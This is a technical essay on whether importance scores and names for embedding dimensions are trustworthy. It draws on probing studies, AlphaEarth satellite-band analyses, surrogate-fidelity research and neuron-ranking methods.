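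Papers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that the representation can't already contain random labels. Its method, which prompts a language model for parts of speech, scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points less than on real ones. Ranked by selectivity, it would be the worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies the word also contains every function of the word, including a random one. High accuracy on a control task can therefore come from the embedding as well as from a surrogate that memorizes easily. In both cases, accuracy on the real task is poor evidence for the intended property.

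### When random features are predictable

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tested a common method for showing that word embeddings contain knowledge. Researchers train a model to predict the features that people have listed for each word (a raven is a bird, is black, can fly) and treat accurate predictions as evidence that the embedding encodes those features. The study used BERT's input vectors for 541 nouns, with 2,526 possible features. The model's ten highest predictions for each noun were compared with the real list using F1, a score that accounts for both missed features and false alarms.

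| What the model had to predict | F1 |
|---|---|
| The real features | 0.25 |
| The real features, with the features themselves as input | 0.27 |
| Features with random categories ("fruit" instead of "bird") | 0.23 |
| Random features, as many per word as in the real list | 0.10 |
| Random numbers in every cell | 0.01 |

The second row shows that the highest score to expect is low. A model that receives the answers as input reaches only 0.27, because it must compress them through a narrow middle layer. The embeddings predicted random features to some extent, but only when the table of those features was mostly empty, like the real one. They could not predict completely random numbers.

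Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that prediction accuracy alone does not show that the embeddings contain the features. They are right, but 0.25 is still well above 0.10, so the real features have some relationship to the embeddings. The small drop with random categories is less surprising than they suggest, because most of a word's roughly 13 features stayed the same.

In a smaller dataset, people rated 534 words on 62 scales such as "taste" and "bright". The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real ratings. The team then replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, and the correlation was still 0.71. They attribute this to the large number of tied ranks. Another likely reason is that scales with long names get high values for almost every word, so a model could do well by ranking the scales the same way for every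 word. An analyst should therefore include a baseline that ignores the embedding and always predicts the average, and a meaningless label with the same structure as the real one.

### Random rotation before refitting

Rotating the embeddings tests whether the encoder's own axes are better units than other directions, which none of the previous checks shows. The analyst standardizes the dimensions, multiplies all embeddings by the same random orthogonal matrix, and trains a new surrogate with the same settings. Repeating this with 20 or more rotations gives a range of results to compare with the original.

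Rotating an embedding preserves all its information and similarities, but trees split on one axis at a time. If a tree model loses accuracy after a random rotation, the original axes must have suited such splits better than random axes do, which is evidence that the original axes carry structure related to the label.

Grinsztajn and colleagues found this effect in ordinary tables, where tree ensembles beat neural networks on the original columns but did worse than them after random rotations. The ResNet, one type of neural network, hardly changed in accuracy because its training doesn't favour any axes. A rotation mixes the useful columns with each other and with irrelevant ones. When the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the trees lost less accuracy. *TabPFN* (2022) also reports that boosted trees are highly sensitive to rotation.

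If trees do equally well on original and rotated embeddings, the encoder's axes are no better than random ones for predicting this label, and the analyst has little basis for naming dimension 17. The analyst can also compare the highest importance score before rotation with the highest score after each of many random rotations. If the original top score is typical of the rotated ones, the top dimension stands out no more than the best of 384 random directions.

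The standardization matters because of outlier dimensions. Suppose one of 384 dimensions is unrelated to emotion and has a standard deviation of 20, while the others have a standard deviation of 1. A tree trained on the original axes can avoid splitting on that dimension. After a random rotation, the dimension adds noise with a standard deviation of about 20/√384, or 1.02, to every new dimension, which is about as much as the other 383 dimensions contribute together. Trees would then lose accuracy even if emotion had no special relationship to the original axes.

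Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights is a good test of the code, because its accuracy should be identical before and after rotation. For trees, the drop in accuracy after rotation has to be larger than the differences between seeds. With Matryoshka embeddings, a full rotation also mixes the blocks that training separated, so the analyst should add a version that rotates only within each block. Even a clear drop does not show which axes are responsible or what they represent.

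### Uses that need no names

Some uses of importance scores don't depend on what the dimensions mean, and the most practical is compression. Storing 1,024 four-byte numbers for each of 100 million documents takes about 410 gigabytes, and dropping half of the dimensions saves about 205. The only question is how much worse search becomes, which anyone can measure.

A ranking is worth computing only if it beats random removal, and even established methods sometimes don't. Takeshita and colleagues compared random removal of half the dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA usually did better, but for E5-large it kept only 90.6% of retrieval performance, while random removal kept 95.9%. No dimension was harmful on every dataset, so a list of dimensions to drop may also work for only one task.

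In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) took a 768-dimensional version of CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, and removed the 164 directions along which its embeddings varied least. On a standard image recognition test, the correct label was among the model's top five answers 91.1% of the time, compared with 91.2% before. Removing 164 of the original dimensions at random reduced this to 89.3% on average over 500 trials. The comparison supports removing the low-variance directions, even if "noise" is the wrong name for them.

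Importance scores can also show which tasks depend on the same dimensions. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, SensorFM, on wearable-device data from five million people. They fitted linear models to its embeddings for 35 health-related tasks, calculated each task's profile of SHAP values over the dimensions, and compared the profiles by cosine similarity. Closely related tasks, such as predicting weight and body mass index, had similar profiles. So did some less obvious pairs, including insulin resistance and a depression score.

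This comparison doesn't require naming the dimensions, but redundancy still affects it. Models for two tasks could use the same information from different dimensions, which would make the tasks look unrelated. Refitting one task's model on different groups of people would show how similar two profiles can be when the task is the same. Training models on shuffled labels would show how much similarity arises by chance. With 35 tasks there are 595 pairs, so a few unexpected matches are likely even if the tasks have nothing in common.

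## What goes wrong when dimensions are given names?

Analysts can compress an embedding using only its dimensions' index numbers, but many also want to know what a high-ranking dimension represents. Satellite data is useful for studying this because several research groups have ranked or interpreted the dimensions of the same public embedding, AlphaEarth Foundations.

AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model, turns a year of observations of a place, including optical and radar images, climate data and elevation, into 64 numbers. Google publishes these numbers for nearly every 10-metre square of land for each year from 2017 to 2024. The dimensions, which geographers call bands, are labelled A00 to A63. In the dataset's catalogue entry, Google tells users to work with all 64 bands together because they "are not independently interpretable". Google's tutorial, *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding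 Dataset*, repeats the warning.

### Specialists and generalists

Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, looked for bands with particular roles in recognizing land cover. They ran more than 130,000 experiments. Each experiment used one of the 11 classes on a global land-cover map, such as water or cropland, and a rectangle of land that almost always contained that class. They trained a random forest or one of three kinds of boosted trees to tell pixels of that class from all others and ranked the 64 bands by MDI. Then they retrained the model on the top band alone, the top two, and so on up to the top 30.

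With only two of the 64 bands, the water models reached an average of 98% of their performance with all 64. Mangroves needed four bands, built-up land five, and shrubland 12. For each class, the researchers then listed the bands that had most often ranked in the top two, including as many bands as that class had needed. They called a band on only one list a "specialist" and a band on several lists a low-, mid- or high-"generalist".

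The study does not compare the top-ranked bands with randomly chosen ones. A few arbitrary dimensions of a text embedding can be enough for an easy classification task, and the same may be true here. Without that comparison, the low numbers are weak evidence that the top-ranked bands are special.

The water specialist is A64 (the study numbers the bands from A01 to A64). It ranked in the top two in 13.9% of the water experiments, compared with the 3.1% (2/64) expected if all bands were equally useful, so A64 is related to water. But each two-band model used the top two bands from its own experiment, so the two-band models in the other 86% of the water experiments did not use A64.

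Two bands are enough for water, but they need not be A62 and A64, the two on the water list. Those were the top two together in at most 14% of the experiments, and the study reports no test of this pair or any other fixed set across regions. The researchers still recommend fixed sets, such as A09 and A35 for monitoring cities.

Random lists would also produce specialists and generalists. The 11 lists have between 2 and 12 places each, 81 in total. A random list with nᵢ places includes any given band with probability pᵢ = nᵢ/64. The probability that a band is on no list is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), or about 0.26, and the other probabilities can be calculated in the same way.

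| Lists a band is on | Role | Bands in the study | Bands expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 21 | 16 |
| 1 | specialist | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | low-generalist | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | mid-generalist | 9 | 6 |
| 4 or more | high-generalist | 3 | 2 |

Random lists would contain slightly more specialists than the real lists do. The real lists are not random, as A64 shows, but the mere existence of specialists and generalists doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the embedding is organized hierarchically.

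A band's role also depends on small differences. A04 ranked in the top two in 10.9% of the wetland experiments and 7.8% of the snow and ice experiments, but it made only the wetland list, so it counts as a wetland specialist. A02 ranked in the top two in 10.9% of the built-up land experiments and 9.8% of the water experiments, but it just missed both lists, so it has no role.

A03 is a high-generalist, a type that the researchers describe as having no dominant association with any class. Yet it ranked in the top two in 15.8% of the snow and ice experiments, more often than A64 did for water. A03 is named "Seasonal snow over open vegetation" because it is on the lists for snow, shrubland, cropland and grassland. It ranked in the top two more often for water (6.6%) than for cropland (5.6%) or grassland (5.5%), but it is not on the water list, which had only two places. A threshold other than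 98% would change the lengths of the lists and the names of some bands. The researchers acknowledge that the categories depend on the threshold.

### Explanations that fit any result

For each specialist, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues give a physical reason why the class should have its own band. Water, for instance, absorbs nearly all near-infrared light and has a smooth texture, so they consider a specific band for water "fully expected". This describes water correctly, but it isn't evidence about A64, because the same explanation would have worked if A12 had come first.

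For bands on several lists, the researchers looked for a property the classes share or, if they found none, for places where the classes occur together. A53 is on the lists for mangroves and for moss and lichen. They named it "Extreme conditions" because mangroves tolerate salt and lichens tolerate cold or drought. A56 is on the lists for built-up land, moss and lichen, and snow and ice, so they named it "High albedo surfaces" (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects).

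This procedure will almost always produce a name. Eleven classes form 55 pairs, and a knowledgeable person can find a shared property or border for most of them. All 23 bands on more than one list got a name. In a fairer test, ecologists would name a mix of real and random combinations of classes without knowing which were real, and other ecologists would rate how convincing the names were. If the names for the random combinations were equally convincing, a convincing name would not be evidence that the band represents the shared property.

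The researchers call their interpretations task-dependent approximations and say they have not validated them against physical variables. But they treat the names as established when they give practical advice, for example by suggesting that coastal managers focus on "mangrove-specific dimensions like A05 and A27".

### A dictionary of bands for the United States

Correlating each band with physical measurements is a more direct way to find out what it tracks. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) builds on a dictionary of the bands that Rahman had made this way. The dictionary uses 12.1 million embeddings from the contiguous United States, each paired with 26 environmental variables. It links A57 to precipitation (with a correlation of 0.78), A40 to land surface temperature (0.78) and A48 to a greenness index (0.73).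 The relationships were stable over the seven years of data, with an average correlation of 0.96 between years.

The follow-up tests whether national patterns also hold locally. For each of 10,000 locations, the researchers took the 100 most similar embeddings, computed their first principal component (the direction along which they vary most), and compared it with the one for the whole country. The absolute cosine between the two averaged 0.17. The paper lists 0.125 as the value for random directions, but its own formula, √(2/(64π)), gives 0.10. Local and national directions are therefore a little more alike than the paper suggests, though still nearly unrelated.

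This result suggests that a band's main association may change with the area, though it concerns combinations of bands and so doesn't refute any single entry in the dictionary. Temperature differs greatly between the north and south of the country but often hardly varies within 50 kilometres, where differences in soil or terrain can matter more. A band that tracks temperature nationally may therefore mostly reflect something else within one county.

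Rahman and colleagues also trained linear models to predict environmental variables from all 64 bands, once for the whole country and once for each of 500 small neighbourhoods. The cosine between the local and national weight vectors was 0.14 for precipitation, 0.21 for temperature and 0.36 for elevation. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since 100 examples are few for estimating 64 weights. The researchers add that the processes shaping the land differ between places, so there is little reason to expect the local weights to match.

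Naming a direction "wetter" also implies that moving an embedding along it should lead to the embedding of a wetter place. The researchers tested this for six properties, looking up the nearest real embedding after each shift. Moving one standard deviation along the directions from the linear models changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations on average, even though those directions predicted the properties well. This result fits poorly with Google's statement that the embeddings keep their meaning under vector arithmetic.

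Rahman and colleagues explain that calling A59 a "temperature dimension" doesn't mean that A59 alone encodes temperature, because the information is spread over groups of correlated bands. They measure this overlap with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. The ratio is 13.3, compared with 64 if all bands were uncorrelated and had equal variance. For bands of equal variance, 13.3 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.25 between two bands. This overlap may be one reason why the top two bands for water changed so much between regions.

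### Correlated bands and important bands in Morocco

*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi et al., 2026) uses both correlations and importance scores, with data from almost 10,000 surveyed fields in Morocco. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict each field's crop type and irrigation method, then ranked the bands by gain and SHAP values. A56, A54 and A52 were the most important for crop type, and A13, A47 and A35 for irrigation method.

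Separately, they correlated the bands with 272 summaries of conventional satellite measurements. The strongest relationships were around 0.7:

- A49 with the greenness index NDVI (0.73)
- A38 with the moisture index NDMI (−0.72)
- A25 with a radar measurement that is sensitive to plant structure (0.71)
- A30 with shortwave infrared reflectance (up to 0.67)

None of these four bands is among the top three for either task. The correlations therefore don't explain the rankings, and the most important bands still have no physical interpretation.

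The evidence for naming A13, the top band for irrigation, "growing season" is weak. The name is plausible because irrigation can affect when crops grow, and in the table of correlations A13 has the strongest correlation of any band with the date when a field is greenest, as measured by the Landsat satellites. But that correlation is only 0.30, which corresponds to 9% of the variation in ranks. When the researchers computed the same date from another satellite, Sentinel-2, A41 had the strongest correlation.

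Even a correlation of 0.7 does not establish what a dimension represents. A49 correlates with NDVI at 0.73, which corresponds to about 53% of the variation in ranks. A linear model with all 64 bands explains 91% of the variation in NDVI, so much of the information about greenness must be in other bands. A38 correlates with the moisture index at −0.72, but also with a bare soil index at 0.68. Both indices compare near-infrared with shortwave infrared light, so they tend to move in opposite directions. These correlations therefore give little reason to name A38 "moisture" rather than "bare soil".

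El Moussaoui and colleagues warn readers to treat the correlations as statistical associations and not as evidence that single dimensions have physical meanings. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe specific dimensions as "strongly encoding" moisture or vegetation and call the embeddings physically interpretable.

### The same bands in different studies

In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to predict corn yields in US counties. Band A05 had by far the highest MDI, followed by A17. They wrote that they did not know why, and they did not give A05 a name. When they used conventional satellite measurements instead, the top feature was a greenness index, which an agronomist can interpret immediately.

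The top bands for predicting soybean yields were very different from those for corn, although conventional measurements had similar importance for the two crops. If band A05 had a simple meaning such as "healthy crops", it should have ranked high for both.

The table compares the top bands across studies. It matches Google's A05 to the land-cover study's A06, on the assumption that the study kept Google's order but numbered the bands from one, which the paper doesn't state.

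| Study and target | Top bands (Google's numbers) | Land-cover lists for the same bands |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, corn yield | A05, A17 | none; shrubland |
| El Moussaoui and colleagues, crop type | A56, A54, A52 | moss/lichen; bare ground and moss/lichen; mangroves and moss/lichen |
| El Moussaoui and colleagues, irrigation | A13, A47, A35 | cropland, grassland and wetland; none; bare ground and wetland |
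| El Moussaoui and colleagues, greenness | A49 | cropland |
| Rahman and colleagues, greenness | A48 | none |
| Rahman and colleagues, precipitation | A57 | none |
| Rahman and colleagues, surface temperature | A40 | grassland |

Some of the matches make sense. The greenness band in Morocco is on the list for cropland, and two of the three irrigation bands are on the list for wetland. Rahman's dictionary also links A56, the top band for Moroccan crops, to leaf area.

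In the land-cover study, however, all three of the top crop bands are also on the list for moss and lichen, which grow mostly on tundra and bare rock. The two lists can both be right, because a band that separates tundra from everything else worldwide may separate orchards from wheat in a region without tundra. If so, the name "moss and lichen" describes only one use of the band.

The numbering also shows that sounding plausible is weak evidence that a name is right. With the shift, Google's A13 corresponds to the land-cover study's "Herbaceous vegetation systems", a reasonable name for a band that helps to identify irrigated fields. A reader who forgot the shift would match it to "Fractional vegetation in drylands" and notice nothing wrong, because that name sounds just as reasonable for Morocco. The same mistake would be easier to notice for A05, the top band for corn yields, because it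 would give "mangroves", which don't grow in Iowa.

### Component 36 and the slums

In *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to find slums in 12 cities and to estimate what share of each pixel the slums cover. The labels came from another model, which detects slums in sharper satellite images. An input called PC36 ranked first by SHAP importance in all four models that estimated density and in two of the four classifiers, and second in the other two classifiers. The researchers call it the most stable dominant dimension of the embedding.

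"PC" stands for principal component, and analysts number components by how much the data varies along them. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the first 32 components. This removed component 36, the most important input for classification, along with 31 others, but the classifiers still reached 98 to 101% of their full performance.

The logistic regression's F1 score fell by only 0.015, and redundancy does not easily explain such a small drop. Principal components are uncorrelated in the data used to compute them, so a regression that relied mainly on component 36 would have no close substitute for it.

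The two analyses also used different training data. For the component experiment, the researchers trained each model on one city in one year, while for the SHAP analysis they used all available years for that city. Component 36 might matter more in the larger dataset, though a difference this large would be surprising.

PC36 may also be a raw AlphaEarth band rather than a principal component. The methods section describes SHAP values for each AlphaEarth dimension, while the results section describes them as values for principal components. If PC36 is a raw band, the contradiction disappears, because the first 32 components are mixtures of all the bands and can together preserve most of that band's information. This would also explain why PC36 ranks first in most cities, since component 36 would be a different direction in each city if the researchers had computed components separately for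 each one. The paper doesn't make clear which it is, so anyone looking for the "slum dimension" would not know whether to look for a component or a band.

The density models' results are consistent with either interpretation. Their performance kept improving until all 64 components were included, so a component after the 32nd could well be important in these models.

### The case for names

The researchers could reply that names don't have to be perfect, because consistent associations are real and useful even if no band has a single meaning. This is their best defence, and much of the evidence supports it. Across thousands of experiments on water, a band would almost never rank in the top two 14% of the time by chance. A correlation of 0.7 across almost 10,000 fields is not a chance result either, even allowing for similarities between neighbouring fields. Google also trained AlphaEarth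 partly to reproduce US maps of land cover and crops, so we would expect the bands to be related to them.

Scientists often use imperfect indicators. Ecologists value NDVI, a ratio of reflected light, even though it doesn't measure plant growth directly, because they know roughly where it works. Someone could use A49 the same way to map greenness quickly in Moroccan farmland. Using fewer bands also saves computation. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues report that their smaller sets cut classification time by 20 to 80%.

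The defence justifies statements such as "A49 correlates with greenness in these fields", but not calling A49 "the greenness band", which suggests that the band measures greenness elsewhere too and nothing else. In the same fields, A49 also correlates at 0.63 with a radar measurement that responds to surface roughness and soil moisture. Someone who wants to measure greenness can do it better by fitting a linear model to all 64 bands than by using A49 alone.

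Software can also pass names on without their caveats. Rahman and colleagues built a system in which a language model answers questions about places and can look up the meaning of each band in the dictionary. Answers scored 3.79 out of 5 with the full system and 3.03 without any satellite data. The experiment doesn't show whether the names helped, because the system also retrieves measurements such as temperature and rainfall, and none of the five versions compared removed only the dictionary.

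### Names chosen after the fact

The same problems arise with text embeddings. An analyst who wants to name dimension 17 usually reads the ten sentences with the highest values and looks for something they have in common. But ten sentences can share many things, including topic, tone, length, tense and punctuation. If the importance ranking came from a model trained to recognize emotion, the analyst will probably look for a shared emotion first and find one.

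An analyst can test a dimension's name by using it to make predictions about sentences they haven't seen. They can write down the name, draw new pairs of sentences, and ask someone who knows only the name which sentence in each pair has the higher value on that dimension. Guessing would be right half the time. The pairs should include sentences with middling values as well as extreme ones, since a name may fit the top 1% of sentences and fail for the rest.

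The analyst should also name random directions from their highest-scoring sentences and test how well those names predict how new sentences score. If they predict as well as the names for the encoder's own dimensions, the names may be informative, but there is no reason to prefer the encoder's dimensions to random directions.

### Names that fit only one dataset

Testing a dimension's name on new examples from the same dataset is not enough, because the name may not fit in another dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences often seemed to share a clear concept in one dataset but suggested a different concept in another. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. The researchers traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space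 and to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

For example, suppose a band's value is g + w, where g is greenness and w is wetness, and the two are uncorrelated. In a region where greenness has a standard deviation of 1 and wetness only 0.2, the band's correlation is 1/√(1² + 0.2²), or 0.98, with greenness and 0.20 with wetness. An analyst there would confidently name the band "greenness", and new examples from the region would confirm the name. In a region where the standard deviations are swapped, another analyst would name the same band "wetness" with equal confidence.

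When both properties vary equally, the band has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The correlations of around 0.7 in Morocco and the United States are therefore about what we would expect if the bands mixed two unrelated properties in equal parts, although they don't establish or rule out such mixing.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that the problem is practical. They trained random forests on corn yields in the eastern part of the US Corn Belt and tested them in the western part. With conventional satellite and climate data, the models explained 66% of the variation in county yields. With AlphaEarth embeddings, they explained 2%. Models of soybean yields trained in the United States did even worse in Argentina, with an R² of −2.13, which is far worse than always predicting the average yield. (The models with conventional data reached 0.27.)

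The relationship between the bands and crop yields clearly depended on the region. A name such as "high corn yield" for A05 might have fitted every county in the training data and still been useless a few hundred kilometres away. Rahman's correlations held up across separate blocks of US territory, so not every association is local. The analyst has to check how widely each one holds, and a name should come with the region and kind of data in which someone has tested it.

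### Names that expire with the encoder

Retraining an encoder can change what a dimension represents, so a dimension's name is valid only for the version in which someone tested it. Standard performance tests may not reveal the change, because rotating an embedding does not affect search results.

According to Google, the published AlphaEarth embeddings come from version 2.1 of the model, whereas the evaluation in the AlphaEarth paper used version 2.0. For version 2.1, Google increased the number of training sequences from 8.4 million to 10.1 million, mainly by adding samples from Antarctica. It also added a US crop map as a training target and gave land-cover maps less weight. Google reports that these changes had no notable effect on performance, but it doesn't state in the catalogue whether dimension A05 in version 2.1 corresponds to A05 in version 2.0.

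Google says the embedding space is consistent from year to year, so a name tested on the 2020 data may well work for 2023. But this applies only to embeddings from the same model, and a future version could make every band name on a list wrong. A program that flags possible mangroves whenever one band exceeds a threshold would still produce a map, but the map could show something other than mangroves.

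Each AlphaEarth image has a tag with the version of the model that produced it, and anyone who publishes a name for a band should record this tag along with the numbering scheme. When a new version appears, the analyst can match its bands to the old ones by correlation, as after any retraining. If no new band closely matches the named one, the analyst has to repeat the correlations and tests on the new embeddings, because the old name no longer applies to any band.

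## Does a high rank show that the network uses the dimension?

A dimension's name can pass every test on new sentences even if no system uses that dimension. To find out which dimensions a network relies on, an analyst needs evidence about the network's behaviour. Importance scores from a surrogate trained on human labels don't provide that evidence, because neither the surrogate's training nor the score calculation uses the network's answers.

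### A concept stored in two dimensions

Suppose two dimensions of an encoder's embedding, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 for emotional sentences and −1 for neutral ones, but the classification layer uses only x₁. A random forest trained on human labels may divide the importance equally between them because their values are identical. Yet flipping the sign of x₁ always changes the network's answer, while changing x₂ has no effect.

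The ranking can also be reversed. Suppose x₁ has the wrong sign for 10% of the sentences, while x₂ always has the right sign. The network uses only x₁, so it is now 90% accurate. A decision tree trained on the labels gets every sentence right by splitting on x₂ alone, so x₂ has an MDI of 0.5 and x₁ has an MDI of 0.

### Training the surrogate on the network's answers

Training the surrogate on the network's answers instead of human labels solves this problem if x₁ is sometimes wrong. A split on x₁ then reproduces all of the network's answers and a split on x₂ only 90% of them, so the tree splits on x₁. But if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both splits reproduce every answer, and the tree may split on x₂ even though the network uses x₁.

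Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate and the model it copies. For yes/no answers, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measure it as the share of inputs on which the two agree. For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared difference,

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))²,

where f(x) is the model's output and g(x) the surrogate's, so a lower D means higher fidelity. Burger also defines a skill score, 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f), which compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r. If r always predicts the model's average output, this is the R² of a copying surrogate.

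Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong feature. In their proof, x₁ follows a normal distribution and x₂ always equals x₁. The model outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always match on real data, so no test on such data can reveal that they use different features.

Agreement also depends on which inputs the analyst tests. If the analyst shuffles x₂ across the sentences in the example with two equal dimensions, a surrogate that uses x₂ agrees with the network only half the time. A new surrogate trained on the network's answers to these shuffled inputs would use x₁. But the encoder never produces vectors in which x₁ and x₂ differ. Burger found a similar problem in census data, where adding random noise to five numerical columns gave about 73% of the records impossible values, mostly negative capital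 gains or losses.

A surrogate can also have high average fidelity but low fidelity where it matters most. In another of Burger's experiments, surrogates copied a small neural network around 50 points that the network rated almost equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The average skill score was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but only 0.26 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so they barely affected the overall score. A surrogate of a sentence classifier could likewise have high overall fidelity and still copy the classifier poorly on borderline sentences.

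### Equal fidelity, different rankings

Several features together can often replace one that is missing, though real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this with records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, each described by 37 features. They built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime, and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates. They then built three surrogates, specifying which of these features each should use or leave out. They showed law students either the model or one surrogate and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

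| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With 41 students in four groups, the percentages in the last column are rough, and the fidelity figures are more important here. A surrogate that left out both of the features the model was designed to use still agreed with the model 98.2% of the time. The researchers deliberately built misleading surrogates, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that a surrogate with 98% fidelity can still be misleading.

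A surrogate can also assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate could use race to make up for its poor fit to age and criminal history, even if COMPAS doesn't use race itself. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

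The examples used to train an explanatory model can change which feature it ranks first, even when no one is trying to mislead. Burger trained a random forest on six columns of census data and explained its predictions for 250 people with LIME, a method that fits a linear model to another model's outputs around one example. Drawing a new sample from the same nearby records changed the top feature in 8% of cases, and shuffling all the columns within the sample changed it in 20.4%. The average squared difference from the forest's outputs stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. An embedding with hundreds of partly redundant dimensions offers far more ways to match a network's outputs equally well using different features.

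Surrogate models of computer simulations have the same problem. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), the ideal way to check a surrogate's explanation is to compute SHAP values on the simulator itself. That is often too slow for a large simulation, but a classification layer on top of an embedding takes almost no time to run. Anyone with access to that layer can shuffle a dimension's values and measure the layer's own loss of accuracy, without training a surrogate.

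### Equations fitted to embeddings

In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) use formulas instead of trees as surrogates. They find the formulas with genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and repeatedly recombines and mutates the best ones. For text, the inputs are the dimensions of embeddings from ModernBERT, a recent text encoder that they left unchanged. The formulas add, subtract, multiply and divide these dimensions to produce a score for each class. The final sentiment model used 31 of the 768 dimensions and had an F1 score of 0.979 on test sentences.

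The researchers describe the formulas as "faithful" explanations that approximate the "decision geometry" with high fidelity. But they trained the formulas to predict the labels in each dataset, not the outputs of a network. The unchanged ModernBERT encoder doesn't classify sentiment, so it made no decisions for the formulas to approximate, and the researchers don't report how well the formulas agree with any network's answers. The paper's introduction more accurately describes the formulas as a summary of "what fixed transformer embeddings encode for a downstream task".

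Dimensions 687 and 112 ranked first and second for sentiment, and they also took the top two places for sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics. An analyst who had seen only the sentiment results might have named dimension 687 "positivity". The dimension may carry information useful for many tasks, or the search may have reused it often.

A high rank doesn't show that the network uses a dimension, because the importance score adds up the absolute size of every term containing that dimension, even if the terms cancel out. For example, if a formula contains e₁₇e₄₀ − e₁₇e₄₁ and dimensions 40 and 41 are nearly equal, the two terms nearly cancel, but both count toward dimension 17's score. The topic formulas also can't be run as printed, because they refer to dimensions 778 and 831, which a 768-dimensional embedding doesn't have.

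### Information that is present but unused

Language models produce their own answers, so researchers can compare what a probe recovers from a model's internal vectors with what the model does. *Before the Choice* (2026) summarizes two 2021 studies that made this comparison. Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can accurately recover properties that a model doesn't need for its task. Elazar and colleagues removed information from the vectors to distinguish what a probe can decode from what affects the model's behaviour.

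In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on a model's final layer, using only the trials on which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe identified the correct candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. The researchers take this as support for the view that the information was "present but not used". But the information may still have raised the probability of the correct candidate, just not enough for the model to choose it.

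### Three ways to rank a model's dimensions

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined the same question for individual dimensions in multilingual BERT, which represents each word by 768 numbers in every layer. Their paper, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, calls these numbers neurons, but they are dimensions of the vector that one layer passes to the next, not the MLP neurons in the 2026 debate. The researchers compared three rankings of the dimensions for grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense.

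The Linear ranking comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. They train a logistic regression to predict a property from the dimensions, with penalties on both the absolute and the squared weights. The first penalty favours using few dimensions, and the second spreads weight across correlated ones. If w_zj is the weight of dimension j for label z, Antverg and Belinkov score the dimension by its average absolute weight over the labels in the set Z:

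Linear score of j = (1/|Z|) Σ_z |w_zj|.

The Gaussian ranking comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), by Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell. Their probe assumes that the vectors for each label z follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ_z and covariance matrix Σ_z. To classify words using only some of the dimensions, it drops the other entries from μ_z and Σ_z, so it needs no retraining. The ranking starts with the dimension that gives the best performance, then repeatedly adds the one that improves performance most. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages and found that capturing most of the information about a property took more dimensions in BERT than in fastText, an older set of word vectors.

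Antverg and Belinkov introduced the third ranking, Probeless, which requires no probe. If q_j(z) is the average value of dimension j for words with label z, its score is

Probeless score of j = Σ_{z,z′} |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|,

summed over pairs of labels. With two labels, this ranks the dimensions by the difference between the two averages. The score doesn't take account of how much the values vary within a label. A dimension whose averages differ by 1 outranks one whose averages differ by 0.5, even if the standard deviations are 20 and 0.1 and only the second dimension separates the labels well.

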